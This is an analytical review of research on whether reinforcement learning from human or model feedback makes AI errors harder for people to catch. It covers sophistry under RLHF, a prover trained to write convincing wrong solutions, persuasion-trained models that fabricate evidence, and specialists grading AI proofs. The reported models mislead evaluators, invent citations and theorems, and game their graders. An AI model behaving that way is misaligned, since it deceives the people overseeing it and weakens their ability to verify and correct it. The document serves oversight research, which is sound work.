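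Shortening the policy's input is harder to defend. A company short of computing power might well shorten long documents, but it would have little reason to train a model mostly on questions that can't be answered from the shortened versions. If it had an answer key, it would probably also notice that the model's accuracy was stuck around 50%.

Chandna and colleagues mainly object that readers of the original paper couldn't have known any of this. Wen and colleagues wrote that they were studying "a standard RLHF pipeline", and contrasted their work with an earlier study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". They still call the pipeline standard in the abstract in the conference proceedings.

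The critics exaggerate slightly when they say the paper never mentions the missing information. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy did receive the opening, so most readers would assume the omission was shorthand.

The disagreement is partly about the word "unintended", and both sides have a point. Nobody rewarded the model for fooling people, so the sophistry was unintended in Wen and colleagues' sense. But the word "standard" led readers to expect evidence about what happens when a competent developer runs ordinary RLHF. The experiment provides little evidence about that, because neither the policy nor the grader could usually know the right answer.

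Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from their users. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about training on feedback from annotators (people whom developers ask to judge outputs), and they think its effect sizes are probably far too large.

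### What the human measurements still show

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with the corrected set-up since then. Researchers still cite the original finding, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats it as the earlier result closest to its own subject.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who include Fluri, argue in *Position* that research on deceptive and other human-like failures in AI often claims more than its evidence supports. Their standards for such claims help sort out what each side has established. To claim that a model's behaviour misleads people, researchers typically need evidence from people, and the effect should hold across reasonable variations of the set-up. Claims about the cause require experiments that intervene on it and rule out other explanations.

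Wen and colleagues have evidence from people, which the rerun lacks. Their control also gives some evidence about the cause within their set-up. But they haven't shown that the effect holds under reasonable variations in the set-up, and the rerun gives some reason to doubt that it would. Chandna and colleagues showed that correctness can rise with a better set-up, but they didn't isolate which change stopped the reward hacking.

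The flaws in the training code affect how the outputs were produced but don't invalidate people's judgements of them. The evaluators had the full passages. Each reading question had only two options, so when the initial and trained models were both wrong, they chose the same one. The increase in false positives on those questions therefore came from the trained model's more persuasive arguments for the same wrong answers.

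The experiment still shows that training against a poorly informed grader can produce outputs that mislead hurried people. Researchers have not settled how often ordinary RLHF does this, and the effect may well be smaller when the grader has enough information to recognise a correct answer.

A developer can check whether the grader is able to catch errors before any expert re-grades the outputs. A medical grader with a reference dose can tell that 400 mEq is wrong. But if a rubric gives points for citing a supporting trial and the grader can't look the trial up, an invented trial will earn the same points as a real one, much as invented quotations did in the reading task.

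## Are errors harder to spot after other kinds of training?

If training removes obvious errors faster than subtle ones, the model's remaining errors will be harder to spot on average, even if the grader never makes a mistake and the model never learns to bluff.

In the bicarbonate question, recommending the whole 780 mEq at once is an obvious error to most physicians. The 400 mEq answer, with its correct formula and sensible explanation, is a subtler one. Suppose a policy makes 100 errors on some set of questions, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and experts catch 95% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones. Training then removes 80% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

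| | Obvious | Subtle | Total | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 100 | 73 | 27 | 73% |
| After training | 12 | 28 | 40 | 22.6 | 17.4 | 56.5% |

The experts' detection rate falls because subtle errors now make up 70% of all errors, up from 40%. The experts are as skilled as before, and no individual error has become more convincing.

The product has still improved, since 17.4 errors get past the experts instead of 27. The number of missed errors would rise only if training added subtle errors. With 12 obvious errors left, there would have to be more than 44 subtle ones. So a falling detection rate is not in itself a reason to stop training.

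This lower detection rate is a reason to be careful with experts' error counts. A developer who counts only the errors that experts catch will see a drop from 73 to 22.6, or 69%, when the total fell from 100 to 40, or 60%. Correcting for missed errors with the old detection rate of 73% doesn't solve this, because the developer would then estimate a total of about 31 errors instead of 40.

Obvious errors might disappear first for two reasons. Mistakes that people notice easily may also be the easiest for a model to learn to avoid. And an imperfect grader probably catches obvious errors more reliably, so training discourages them more consistently.

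Selective removal differs from the problem in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the same wrong answers came with better arguments. A better grader won't necessarily prevent selective removal.

### Obvious and elusive mistakes about pictures

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly training removes obvious and elusive errors from models that answer questions about images. They asked 65 volunteers to judge claims about pictures. Five people judged each claim, and each had 20 seconds. A false claim counted as obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the group was slow. For example, four of five people rejected a false claim that the sky above a boat was cloudless, but only one of five rejected a false claim suggesting that the boat was wooden.

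The researchers then trained three small models with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, DAPO, and rewarded only correct answers. The grader was a language model that was given the picture and a human-reviewed reference answer, so it had much better information than the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

The accuracies before and after training show how many of the errors on each kind of question disappeared:

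| Model | Obvious errors removed | Elusive errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49% | 34% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 58% | 36% |

Training removed obvious errors faster than less obvious ones in all three models, though the difference was smaller than in the invented example. This is fairly direct evidence that training removes errors selectively, because the volunteers sorted the claims independently of what the trained models did with them.

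### A penalty for errors that people miss

To counter this, Pang and colleagues made mistakes more costly on questions where people tend to miss them. Let a be the share of volunteers who judged the claim correctly. In simplified form, the reward is:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 |
| Wrong | −k × (1 − a) |

The number k sets the strength of the penalty and starts at 0.5. A wrong answer about the cloudless sky, where a is 0.8, gets −0.1, and a wrong answer about the wooden boat, where a is 0.2, gets −0.4. The algorithm compares answers to the same question, so the penalty's effect depends on the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers, which is 1.1 for the sky and 1.4 for the boat. During training, k rises when the model makes more hard-to-spot errors than a fixed limit and falls when it makes fewer.

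The penalty depends on the question, not on how the model words its answer. It therefore focuses training more on errors that people miss, but doesn't reward clearer writing.

The penalty raised accuracy on elusive questions by about 6 to 10 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Overall accuracy also rose slightly in all three models, so this version of the remedy seems to have little downside.

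Pang and colleagues then tested, for the LLaVA model only, whether people could spot the errors. The untrained model and the two trained versions described the same pictures, and the researchers picked 100 false sentences from each. Ten participants judged whether each sentence matched its picture, without knowing which model had written it.

| LLaVA version | Errors detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|
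| Before training | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Trained on correctness only | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| Trained with the penalty | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

The ten-point fall after ordinary training is what selective removal would cause, but it could be partly or wholly due to chance. Pang and colleagues report no margins of error. With 100 sentences per model and one verdict on each, the difference between 70% and 60% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. There must have been more verdicts than that, since 100 can't produce a rate of 77.2%. But extra verdicts on the same sentence reduce the margin less than new sentences would, because if one person misses a false detail, others are likely to miss it too.

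The 17-point difference between the two kinds of training is more convincing than the seven-point rise above the untrained model, because only the 17-point difference exceeds even the wide margin. All these figures come from one training run per method, so another run might give different ones.

Selective removal could account for much of the ten-point fall in detection, if the fall is real. If the test questions had the same mix as the whole dataset, obvious errors made up about 52% of LLaVA's errors on false claims before training and 41% afterwards. With the catch rates from the invented example, that shift would lower detection by about six points.

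This explanation fits the result for the penalty less well. Even with the penalty, training removed a larger share of LLaVA's obvious errors (61%) than of its elusive ones (48%). Detection should therefore have fallen slightly, but it rose. The rise may be due to chance, or the penalty may have affected the models' descriptions in ways that their accuracy on the questions doesn't reflect.

The researchers wanted plenty of errors to study, so they prompted the models to describe each picture "boldly" and to guess confidently about blurred or partly hidden details. A model that flags details it can't make out would produce a different mix of errors. The researchers also found the false sentences by inspecting the pictures, so the test leaves out any errors they missed.

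### When correct answers come with unreadable reasoning

Selectively removing errors doesn't change the ones that remain, but training can also change how a model writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems in an earlier experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Software checked the model's final answer and rewarded the model if the answer was right, regardless of the working.

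The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. The solutions had lost what the researchers call legibility, which is how easily a reader can check whether a solution is correct.

To measure this, the researchers hired 75 people to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They later excluded four whose verdicts were no better than chance. People could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones before the reinforcement learning, but became slower and less accurate as it went on. According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's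 solutions. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where people most need to be able to check its work.

However, the contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the researchers measured their accuracy on both together, so rejecting a correct solution because it made no sense also lowered the score. The experiment therefore shows that people became worse at checking, but not how often they accepted wrong solutions. The difference matters to a developer who re-grades outputs, because an expert who rejects good answers will at least disagree with an accurate grader, and the developer can look into why.

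This may also explain why the result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' control, in which rewarding only true correctness raised the false positive rate much less than the flawed rewards did. Training on correctness might make a solution harder to follow without making it more persuasive. The conditions also differed greatly. Wen and colleagues' programmers had ten minutes and could run the program, while Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had 45 seconds and had to do the sums in their heads. More time might have helped a lot with solutions that were merely long, but probably less with unintelligible ones.

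### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions legible by adding a much smaller model to the training. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions, and the small one, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover.

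In each round of training, the verifier first learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using solutions whose correctness is known. The prover, a single model, then gets new problems and an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In both roles it should write solutions that convince the verifier, but they should be correct when it is helpful and incorrect when it is sneaky.

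The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with its average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role:

| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above average and is correct | + margin above average | − margin above average |
| Scores above average and is wrong | − margin above average | + margin above average |
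| Scores average or below | −1 | −1 |

At the end of the round, the sneaky prover's best fakes go into the next verifier's training data, and that verifier learns to reject them. The sneaky prover then has to find new tricks, and the helpful prover has to satisfy a verifier that is harder to fool.

One of the problems says that Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is therefore 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then made an obvious multiplication error, claiming that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 15 × 5 = 75. The arithmetic here is correct, and the only mistake is using the father's multiplier for Shawna, which a reader has to go back to the question to catch.

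The helpful prover's solutions became more often correct and easier for people to judge. By the last round, the contractors judged them as accurately as they had judged the solutions from before the reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers because no human had taken part in the training. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of transfer from grader to human, but here it made the solutions easier for people to check.

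OpenAI says that the method improved performance only half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that it might shrink if one model solved the problem without having to make its solution legible and another rewrote the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes this arrangement, with a "translator" trained to rewrite a fixed model's solutions so that they are easier to check.

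The evidence that the sneaky prover's subtler mistakes fooled people is weaker. People's accuracy fell from round to round, but in a pilot with only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected the trend. The sneaky prover was also instructed to deceive, so its success is weak evidence that training makes errors harder to spot unintentionally.

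The size of the verifier mattered too. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved the problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. But a very capable grader might not encourage clear writing, plausibly because it can follow reasoning that people can't. A developer who picks the strongest available model as a grader may get more accurate verdicts but less readable answers.

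The method also needs problems with known answers, to train the verifier and to reward the prover. It could help in medicine or law only if clear explanation learned in subjects like maths carries over. Kirchner and colleagues hope it will, but they trained on only one set of maths problems.

### Rewarding a change of mind

The experiments with pictures and maths rewarded correct answers. A reward for changing somebody's beliefs can be as high for a false claim as for a true one.

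Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model rather than a human, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

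The smaller of the two main models raised a juror's probability, which began at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after it. It also made up more evidence after training, going from about one piece per trial to more than six. In an 1804 case, a man had shot someone dressed in white during a ghost scare. A model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence on record didn't support.

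But the later fabrications were easier for models to spot. Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each of three points in training and asked the models whether each claim was true of the case. Each model accepted fewer claims from late in training than from the start. Training had made the fabrications more frequent but also cruder, perhaps because training with the juror didn't reward the prosecutor for making them subtle.

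As training went on, the model more often accepted invented claims as true, even when asked about them outside the trial. Some of the increase in errors may therefore reflect confusion about the evidence rather than an attempt to deceive.

The same language model played the juror and audited the prosecutor's arguments for fabrications. As a juror it became much more willing to convict, but when asked to look for invented evidence, it found many examples. An evaluator can therefore be persuaded by an argument even when it is able to detect the errors, so human reviewers who check each claim may do better than those who only decide whether the whole argument is convincing.

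Wei and colleagues also reduced the misconduct by subtracting 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each type of improper tactic it used. These tactics fell by more than half, but the prosecutors also became much less persuasive than they were without the penalty. Models trained to recognise fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly, but this did little to stop them from fabricating.

The best evidence on human audiences comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. In one version, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift somebody's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This favours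 the same kind of reply as reinforcement learning would, but it isn't reinforcement learning because the chatbot itself doesn't change.

With open models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear gain in persuasion. So selecting for persuasion, rather than exposure to persuasive text, caused the loss of accuracy.

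When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness was associated with making more factual claims, true or false, and models that make more claims also tend to get more of them wrong. The researchers cautiously conclude that the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product than a cause.

This is less worrying than a model learning to lie, but it still makes the output harder to check. In the most persuasive conditions, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. A reviewer would have about four times as many claims to check, presumably in the same amount of time.

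Both persuasion studies found more falsehood, but neither tested whether people looking for errors would find a smaller share of them. The picture and maths experiments did test how well people could check outputs, and people did worse after the models were trained on correctness. However, the evidence for pictures is thin, and the maths results don't separate the two kinds of mistake.

None of these evaluators was a specialist judging work in their own field. Specialists would find more errors obvious to begin with, so training that removes obvious errors first may leave fewer that they can't see. But training can still make the remaining errors harder for specialists to spot if they catch some kinds less often than others and training removes those kinds more slowly.

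## Are specialists fooled as well?

In February 2026, OpenAI said that six proofs by one of its models were probably correct, and within a week it withdrew one of them. The proofs were answers to First Proof, a challenge in which 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research. The mathematicians already had a proof of about five pages or less for each question, which they kept encrypted until the deadline on 13 February (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The people who judged the answers included professional mathematicians in the same fields, who know far more about their subject than the students and freelancers in the earlier experiments.

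### A proof that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI posted its model's attempts a minute after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, mathematicians were already pointing to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI listed only five proofs as likely correct and conceded that the one for problem 2 was wrong.

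OpenAI had relied on expert feedback for its list. It says the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians changed its mind about problem 2, but it doesn't name the experts, say how long they spent on the proof or describe the mistake.

The episode partly resembles expert re-grading because the proofs came from successive versions of a model still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and OpenAI estimates that later versions solved at least three more. But the company doesn't say how it rewarded the model, and its procedure was less strict than a proper check. Staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. When people choose between attempts, they favour the one they find most convincing, which may not be the correct one.

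Paul Nelson, who set problem 2, discussed a different proof in his official commentary, one the organisers had obtained from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in their own trial. OpenAI's proof may have contained the same mistake, since the commentary helped change the company's mind, but neither source confirms this.

ChatGPT's proof required showing that a certain integral isn't zero. An integral adds up many values, which can cancel each other out. ChatGPT tried to choose a function for which all the non-zero values would be equal, so that nothing could cancel. Nelson tried this idea on the simplest case, where the integral becomes a Gauss sum, whose terms usually differ. The plan therefore couldn't work, and the proof had to contain a false statement. Nelson looked for the first claim about the function that was too strong to be true, and found it in an existence result that ChatGPT had called "standard".

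Mohammed Abouzaid found the mistakes in two proofs for problem 8 in much the same way. The problem is whether a surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed in a particular way. Both proofs smoothed the surface near each corner and along each edge, but neither showed that these steps were compatible, so Abouzaid knew each had a gap before he found it. In one proof, he located the gap only "after a careful reading". According to that proof, one can choose regions around the edges that don't overlap the regions around the corners, but they have to overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

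That mistake looks elementary once somebody points it out, which may be part of why it is hard to find. Someone who can write fluently about advanced geometry rarely gets such things wrong, so an expert has little reason to check them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid remarks that one is tempted to say "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake". In the same article, Daniel Litt, a mathematician who wasn't involved in First Proof, describes models that overstate a result they cite or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

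Nelson and Abouzaid also had an advantage over most re-graders because each had his own correct proof. They could reject a whole strategy and then search for the line where it failed. A physician who re-grades an answer about an unusual patient may have no independent solution to compare it with.

### When Google's experts took a second look

Google reported its experts' mistakes in more detail. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on all ten problems. Both returned proofs for the same six. The team e-mailed its first verdicts to the organisers shortly before the deadline and revised them after consulting more mathematicians.

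A Gemini model had already screened the proofs, following a prompt to act as a journal reviewer and label each one correct, fixable or wrong. This was a filter rather than a training reward, but it allows a comparison between an automatic grader and experts on the same outputs. The table shows the most informative cases.

| Proof | Automatic check | Experts before the deadline | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
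| Problem 7, version A | fixable | incorrect | critically flawed |
| Problem 7, version B | correct | probably incorrect | correct |
| Problem 8, version A | correct | correct (3 of 3) | inadequate |
| Problem 8, version B | correct | correct (3 of 3) | correct (5 of 7) |
| Problem 10, version A | correct | incorrect | correct |

Version A's proof for problem 7 did not fool the experts, who were confident from the start that it was wrong. The proof assumed that a shape's Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape, must be even if the shape has a symmetry that swaps all its points in pairs. This holds for finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones. The automatic check classified the proof as needing only repairs and rewrote it, but the flaw survived. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which also used this proof to test an AI checker,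 describes the error as "highly concealed" and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty formulating a precise disproof. A developer who compared the experts' verdict with the automatic one would have found a weakness in the grader.

Re-grading can't detect failures like Version A's proof for problem 8. The automatic check labelled the proof correct, a rating the prompt reserved for flawless proofs. Three experts also accepted it after what Feng and colleagues call "quick appraisals". When they looked more closely, at least one found gaps that were "arguably errors", and the team changed its verdict.

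The weak point was again how to join the smoothing near the corners to the smoothing along the edges. Abouzaid's commentary came out at the deadline, before the experts returned to the proof, so they may have learned from it where to look.

The other two reversals went in the opposite direction and had more ordinary causes. Version B's proof for problem 7 arrived late. The team had limited expertise in the area and guessed that the proof was wrong because earlier proofs of similar complexity had been wrong. The verdict on problem 10 came from a miscommunication. In both cases the automatic check had been right, so disagreement with an expert doesn't prove that a grader has made a mistake.

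Version B's proof for problem 8 shows how much experts' verdicts can depend on the standard they apply. Three specialists in the relevant field had accepted it, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so the team gathered seven opinions. Five accepted the proof, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field thought it left out too much detail. No one claimed to have found an error. Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the proof met the team's chosen standard, "publishable after minor revisions".

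Three of the nine verdicts that the team sent to the organisers for these two versions later changed. This is too few to estimate an error rate, and only one of the three involved experts accepting a wrong or inadequate proof. The developers also reached the later verdicts themselves, although they consulted mathematicians outside the team.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers hadn't formally graded the first batch of answers and found some of them nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, they set ten new problems, ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the results (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

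The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built around public models. One system failed to return an answer to one problem, which left 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The people who wrote the problems had suggested referees with expertise in the area. At least one referee knew the material very well, because he was judging arguments that the systems had taken from his own paper without crediting it.

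The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each solution received two or three reports, so each referee wrote between 2.6 and 3.9 on average and could spend about half a day or more on each. Referees could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements. The organisers then combined the reports into a single verdict.

| Final verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
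| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Rejected | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. The organisers told referees to treat a mathematical gap in a solution as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without checking the repair themselves. This rule is useful for other kinds of re-grading too, because it replaces a vague judgement about seriousness with a decision the expert can imagine making.

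Referees mostly agreed, and the disagreements the organisers describe were between neighbouring verdicts. On one solution to problem 1, one referee saw essentially no flaws while another wanted minor revisions to unclear wording. Referees debated whether one solution to problem 8 needed major revisions or should be rejected. A few answers were so close to the pass mark that published scores for the best system differ. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, in Scientific American, gives "six or seven" out of ten, while *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives six.

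The organisers reported no later reversals, but their report came out two days after grading ended, which left hardly any time for them. In the first batch, OpenAI took six days to give up its proof for problem 2. The second batch therefore shows that specialists can reject many bad proofs and largely agree with each other, but not how many of the 17 passing solutions contain errors that all their referees missed.

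### What made the errors hard to find

The referees noticed that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hard ones. The systems sometimes claimed that a crucial step followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain the result. This can mislead a reader who judges a proof by how careful it looks overall, because the careful parts were the ones least likely to be wrong.

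One solution to problem 5 required a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited guaranteed the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions whose total size is zero. This step was labelled the "key point" in the solution. All three referees recommended rejection, and the organisers comment that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

Two solutions to problem 3 relied on results that the cited papers don't seem to contain. The referees constructed a counterexample to a central claim in one solution. In the other, they recognised that even a slightly weaker version of a claim would settle a form of an open conjecture. A less specialised reader would have taken these for ordinary citations.

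ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 invented a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. This made the rest of the proof trivial. All three referees noticed. The false citation resembles the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but it didn't fool these mathematicians, who knew the literature and had hours to check the proof.

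Some unsupported claims are harder to dismiss. The disputed solution to problem 8 also presented a claim as a known fact, citing one source that covered only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it. They could see that the proof was incomplete, but they had to do mathematical work of their own to judge how serious the gap was.

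Correct solutions could be hard to check too. One referee found the arguments in a flawless solution to problem 6 so tangled that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". According to Moskowitz, mathematicians needed hours to decipher some correct answers. If a re-grader's time is fixed, such answers leave less of it for the wrong ones. Peer review of a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, as Scientific American notes, and few developers can wait that long to have a checkpoint graded.

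What an expert did before approving a proof also matters. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines the assessments of ten later results from OpenAI, warns that a collection of favourable reports can make a matter look settled when it isn't. One reviewer may have reconstructed the whole argument while another accepted the results it cites without checking them, yet an agreement rate counts both reports equally. For those ten results, OpenAI's model also produced formal proofs that software can check.

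### Agreement between proof graders

Research-level proofs are scarce, so larger studies of grading use competition problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Two people judging whether the same proof was correct agreed about 90% of the time.

Any estimate of the specialists' error rate from how often they agreed depends on whether they made the same mistakes. If two graders err independently and at the same rate, 90% agreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. If they tend to overlook the same errors, each could be wrong much more often.

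An automatic grader can also catch a problem that an expert has missed. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., 2025), which introduced the IMO-ProofBench test, remarks that its automatic grader can notice problems that human graders overlook. A developer who always sides with the expert would then overrule a grader that was right. The two Aletheia proofs that the team at first wrongly marked down point to the same risk.

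### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical researchers have measured the effect of wrong machine advice more directly by deliberately giving it to doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

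| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have hidden the difference.

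Part of the drop presumably comes from correct suggestions, which helped the radiologists with some images they would otherwise have misjudged, and the rest from the harm done by wrong advice. Comparing these results with the same radiologists' unaided performance would separate the two effects.

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw recommendations without errors, and the other saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, so knowing that such systems make mistakes didn't fully protect them.

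These doctors were diagnosing patients or reading images with a machine's help. An expert who re-grades outputs is there to find fault with the machine's answer, which should make them more suspicious. But the re-grader also starts from a suggested answer, even if developers hide the automatic grader's score. A physician who reads a fluent case for giving 400 mEq of bicarbonate may find that figure more reasonable than if they had first calculated a dose themselves.

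### Did training make these specialists worse?

The mathematicians and doctors sometimes accepted wrong answers, but none of these studies shows that reinforcement learning made them do so more often. To show this, a study would need specialists to judge outputs from before and after training, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and a reliable way to establish which outputs were correct.

The mammography study couldn't show whether reinforcement learning misleads specialists, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. Qazi and colleagues also planted their errors, and they compared good advice with bad advice rather than an earlier model with a later one. Google's two versions of Aletheia used different underlying models, so they weren't the same policy at two points in training. The second batch of First Proof compared finished systems, whose results also depended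 on how each team had arranged its models.

OpenAI came closest to testing this, since experts saw proofs from a model while it was being trained. But the company reported only which proofs it believed were correct at the end, not the experts' verdicts on each version of the model. The published list would look the same if later versions had produced fewer wrong proofs but each one had been harder to refute.

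First Proof gives some reason to doubt that specialists would do as badly as the hurried readers in the first experiment. Its specialists caught invented theorems, misused results and a flaw that an automatic check had failed to repair. Google's experts accepted an inadequate proof after reading it quickly, but changed their minds after a closer reading. In the first batch, though, the correction of OpenAI's problem 2 came from public scrutiny and a commentary by the person who set the question. A developer who sends each answer in a private sample to a single expert has neither of these checks.

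## When does agreement with experts stop tracking correctness?

Agreement between a grader and an expert can rise while both become less accurate, if they increasingly accept the same wrong answers. In an invented example, a developer re-grades 100 outputs early in training and another 100 late. In each batch, 60 outputs are correct, and the grader and the expert accept all 60.

Early in training, the expert accepts 20% of the 40 wrong outputs and the grader accepts 30%. Their mistakes are independent, so the expert is no more likely to accept a wrong output that the grader accepts than one the grader rejects. They agree in accepting 20% × 30% = 6% of the wrong outputs, or 2.4, and in rejecting 80% × 70% = 56%, or 22.4. Late in training, the expert accepts 60% of the wrong outputs (24), and the grader accepts 70% (28), including all 24 that the expert accepts.

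| Outputs per 100 | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, both accept | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, both accept | 2.4 | 24 |
| Wrong, only the grader accepts | 9.6 | 4 |
| Wrong, only the expert accepts | 5.6 | 0 |
| Wrong, both reject | 22.4 | 12 |
| **Agreement rate** | **84.8%** | **96%** |
| **Grader's accuracy** | **88%** | **72%** |

The agreement rate counts the outputs on which the two verdicts match, or 60 + 2.4 + 22.4 = 84.8 early and 60 + 24 + 12 = 96 late. The grader's accuracy counts the correct outputs it accepts and the wrong ones it rejects, or 60 + 28 = 88 early and 60 + 12 = 72 late. Agreement therefore rises by about 11 points while accuracy falls by 16.

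The developer also sees the expert approve 84% of outputs instead of 68%, as if the policy had improved. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

With yes-or-no verdicts, the grader and the expert disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. This gives a simple formula:

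disagreement = grader's errors + expert's errors − 2 × shared errors

In the example, disagreement is 12 + 8 − 4.8 = 15.2 early and 28 + 24 − 48 = 4 late. The developer knows only these totals. If the expert never errs, disagreement equals the grader's error rate. If the expert errs only on outputs that the grader gets right, disagreement overstates the grader's errors, but it still rises whenever either of them gets worse. Shared errors make disagreement misleading, so agreement is informative only while the expert and the grader err on different outputs.

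When both error rates are high, agreement is a weak signal of correctness even if the errors are independent, because some will coincide by chance. If the late errors had been independent, agreement would have been 81.6%, only about three points below the early figure, although the grader's accuracy had dropped by 16 points.

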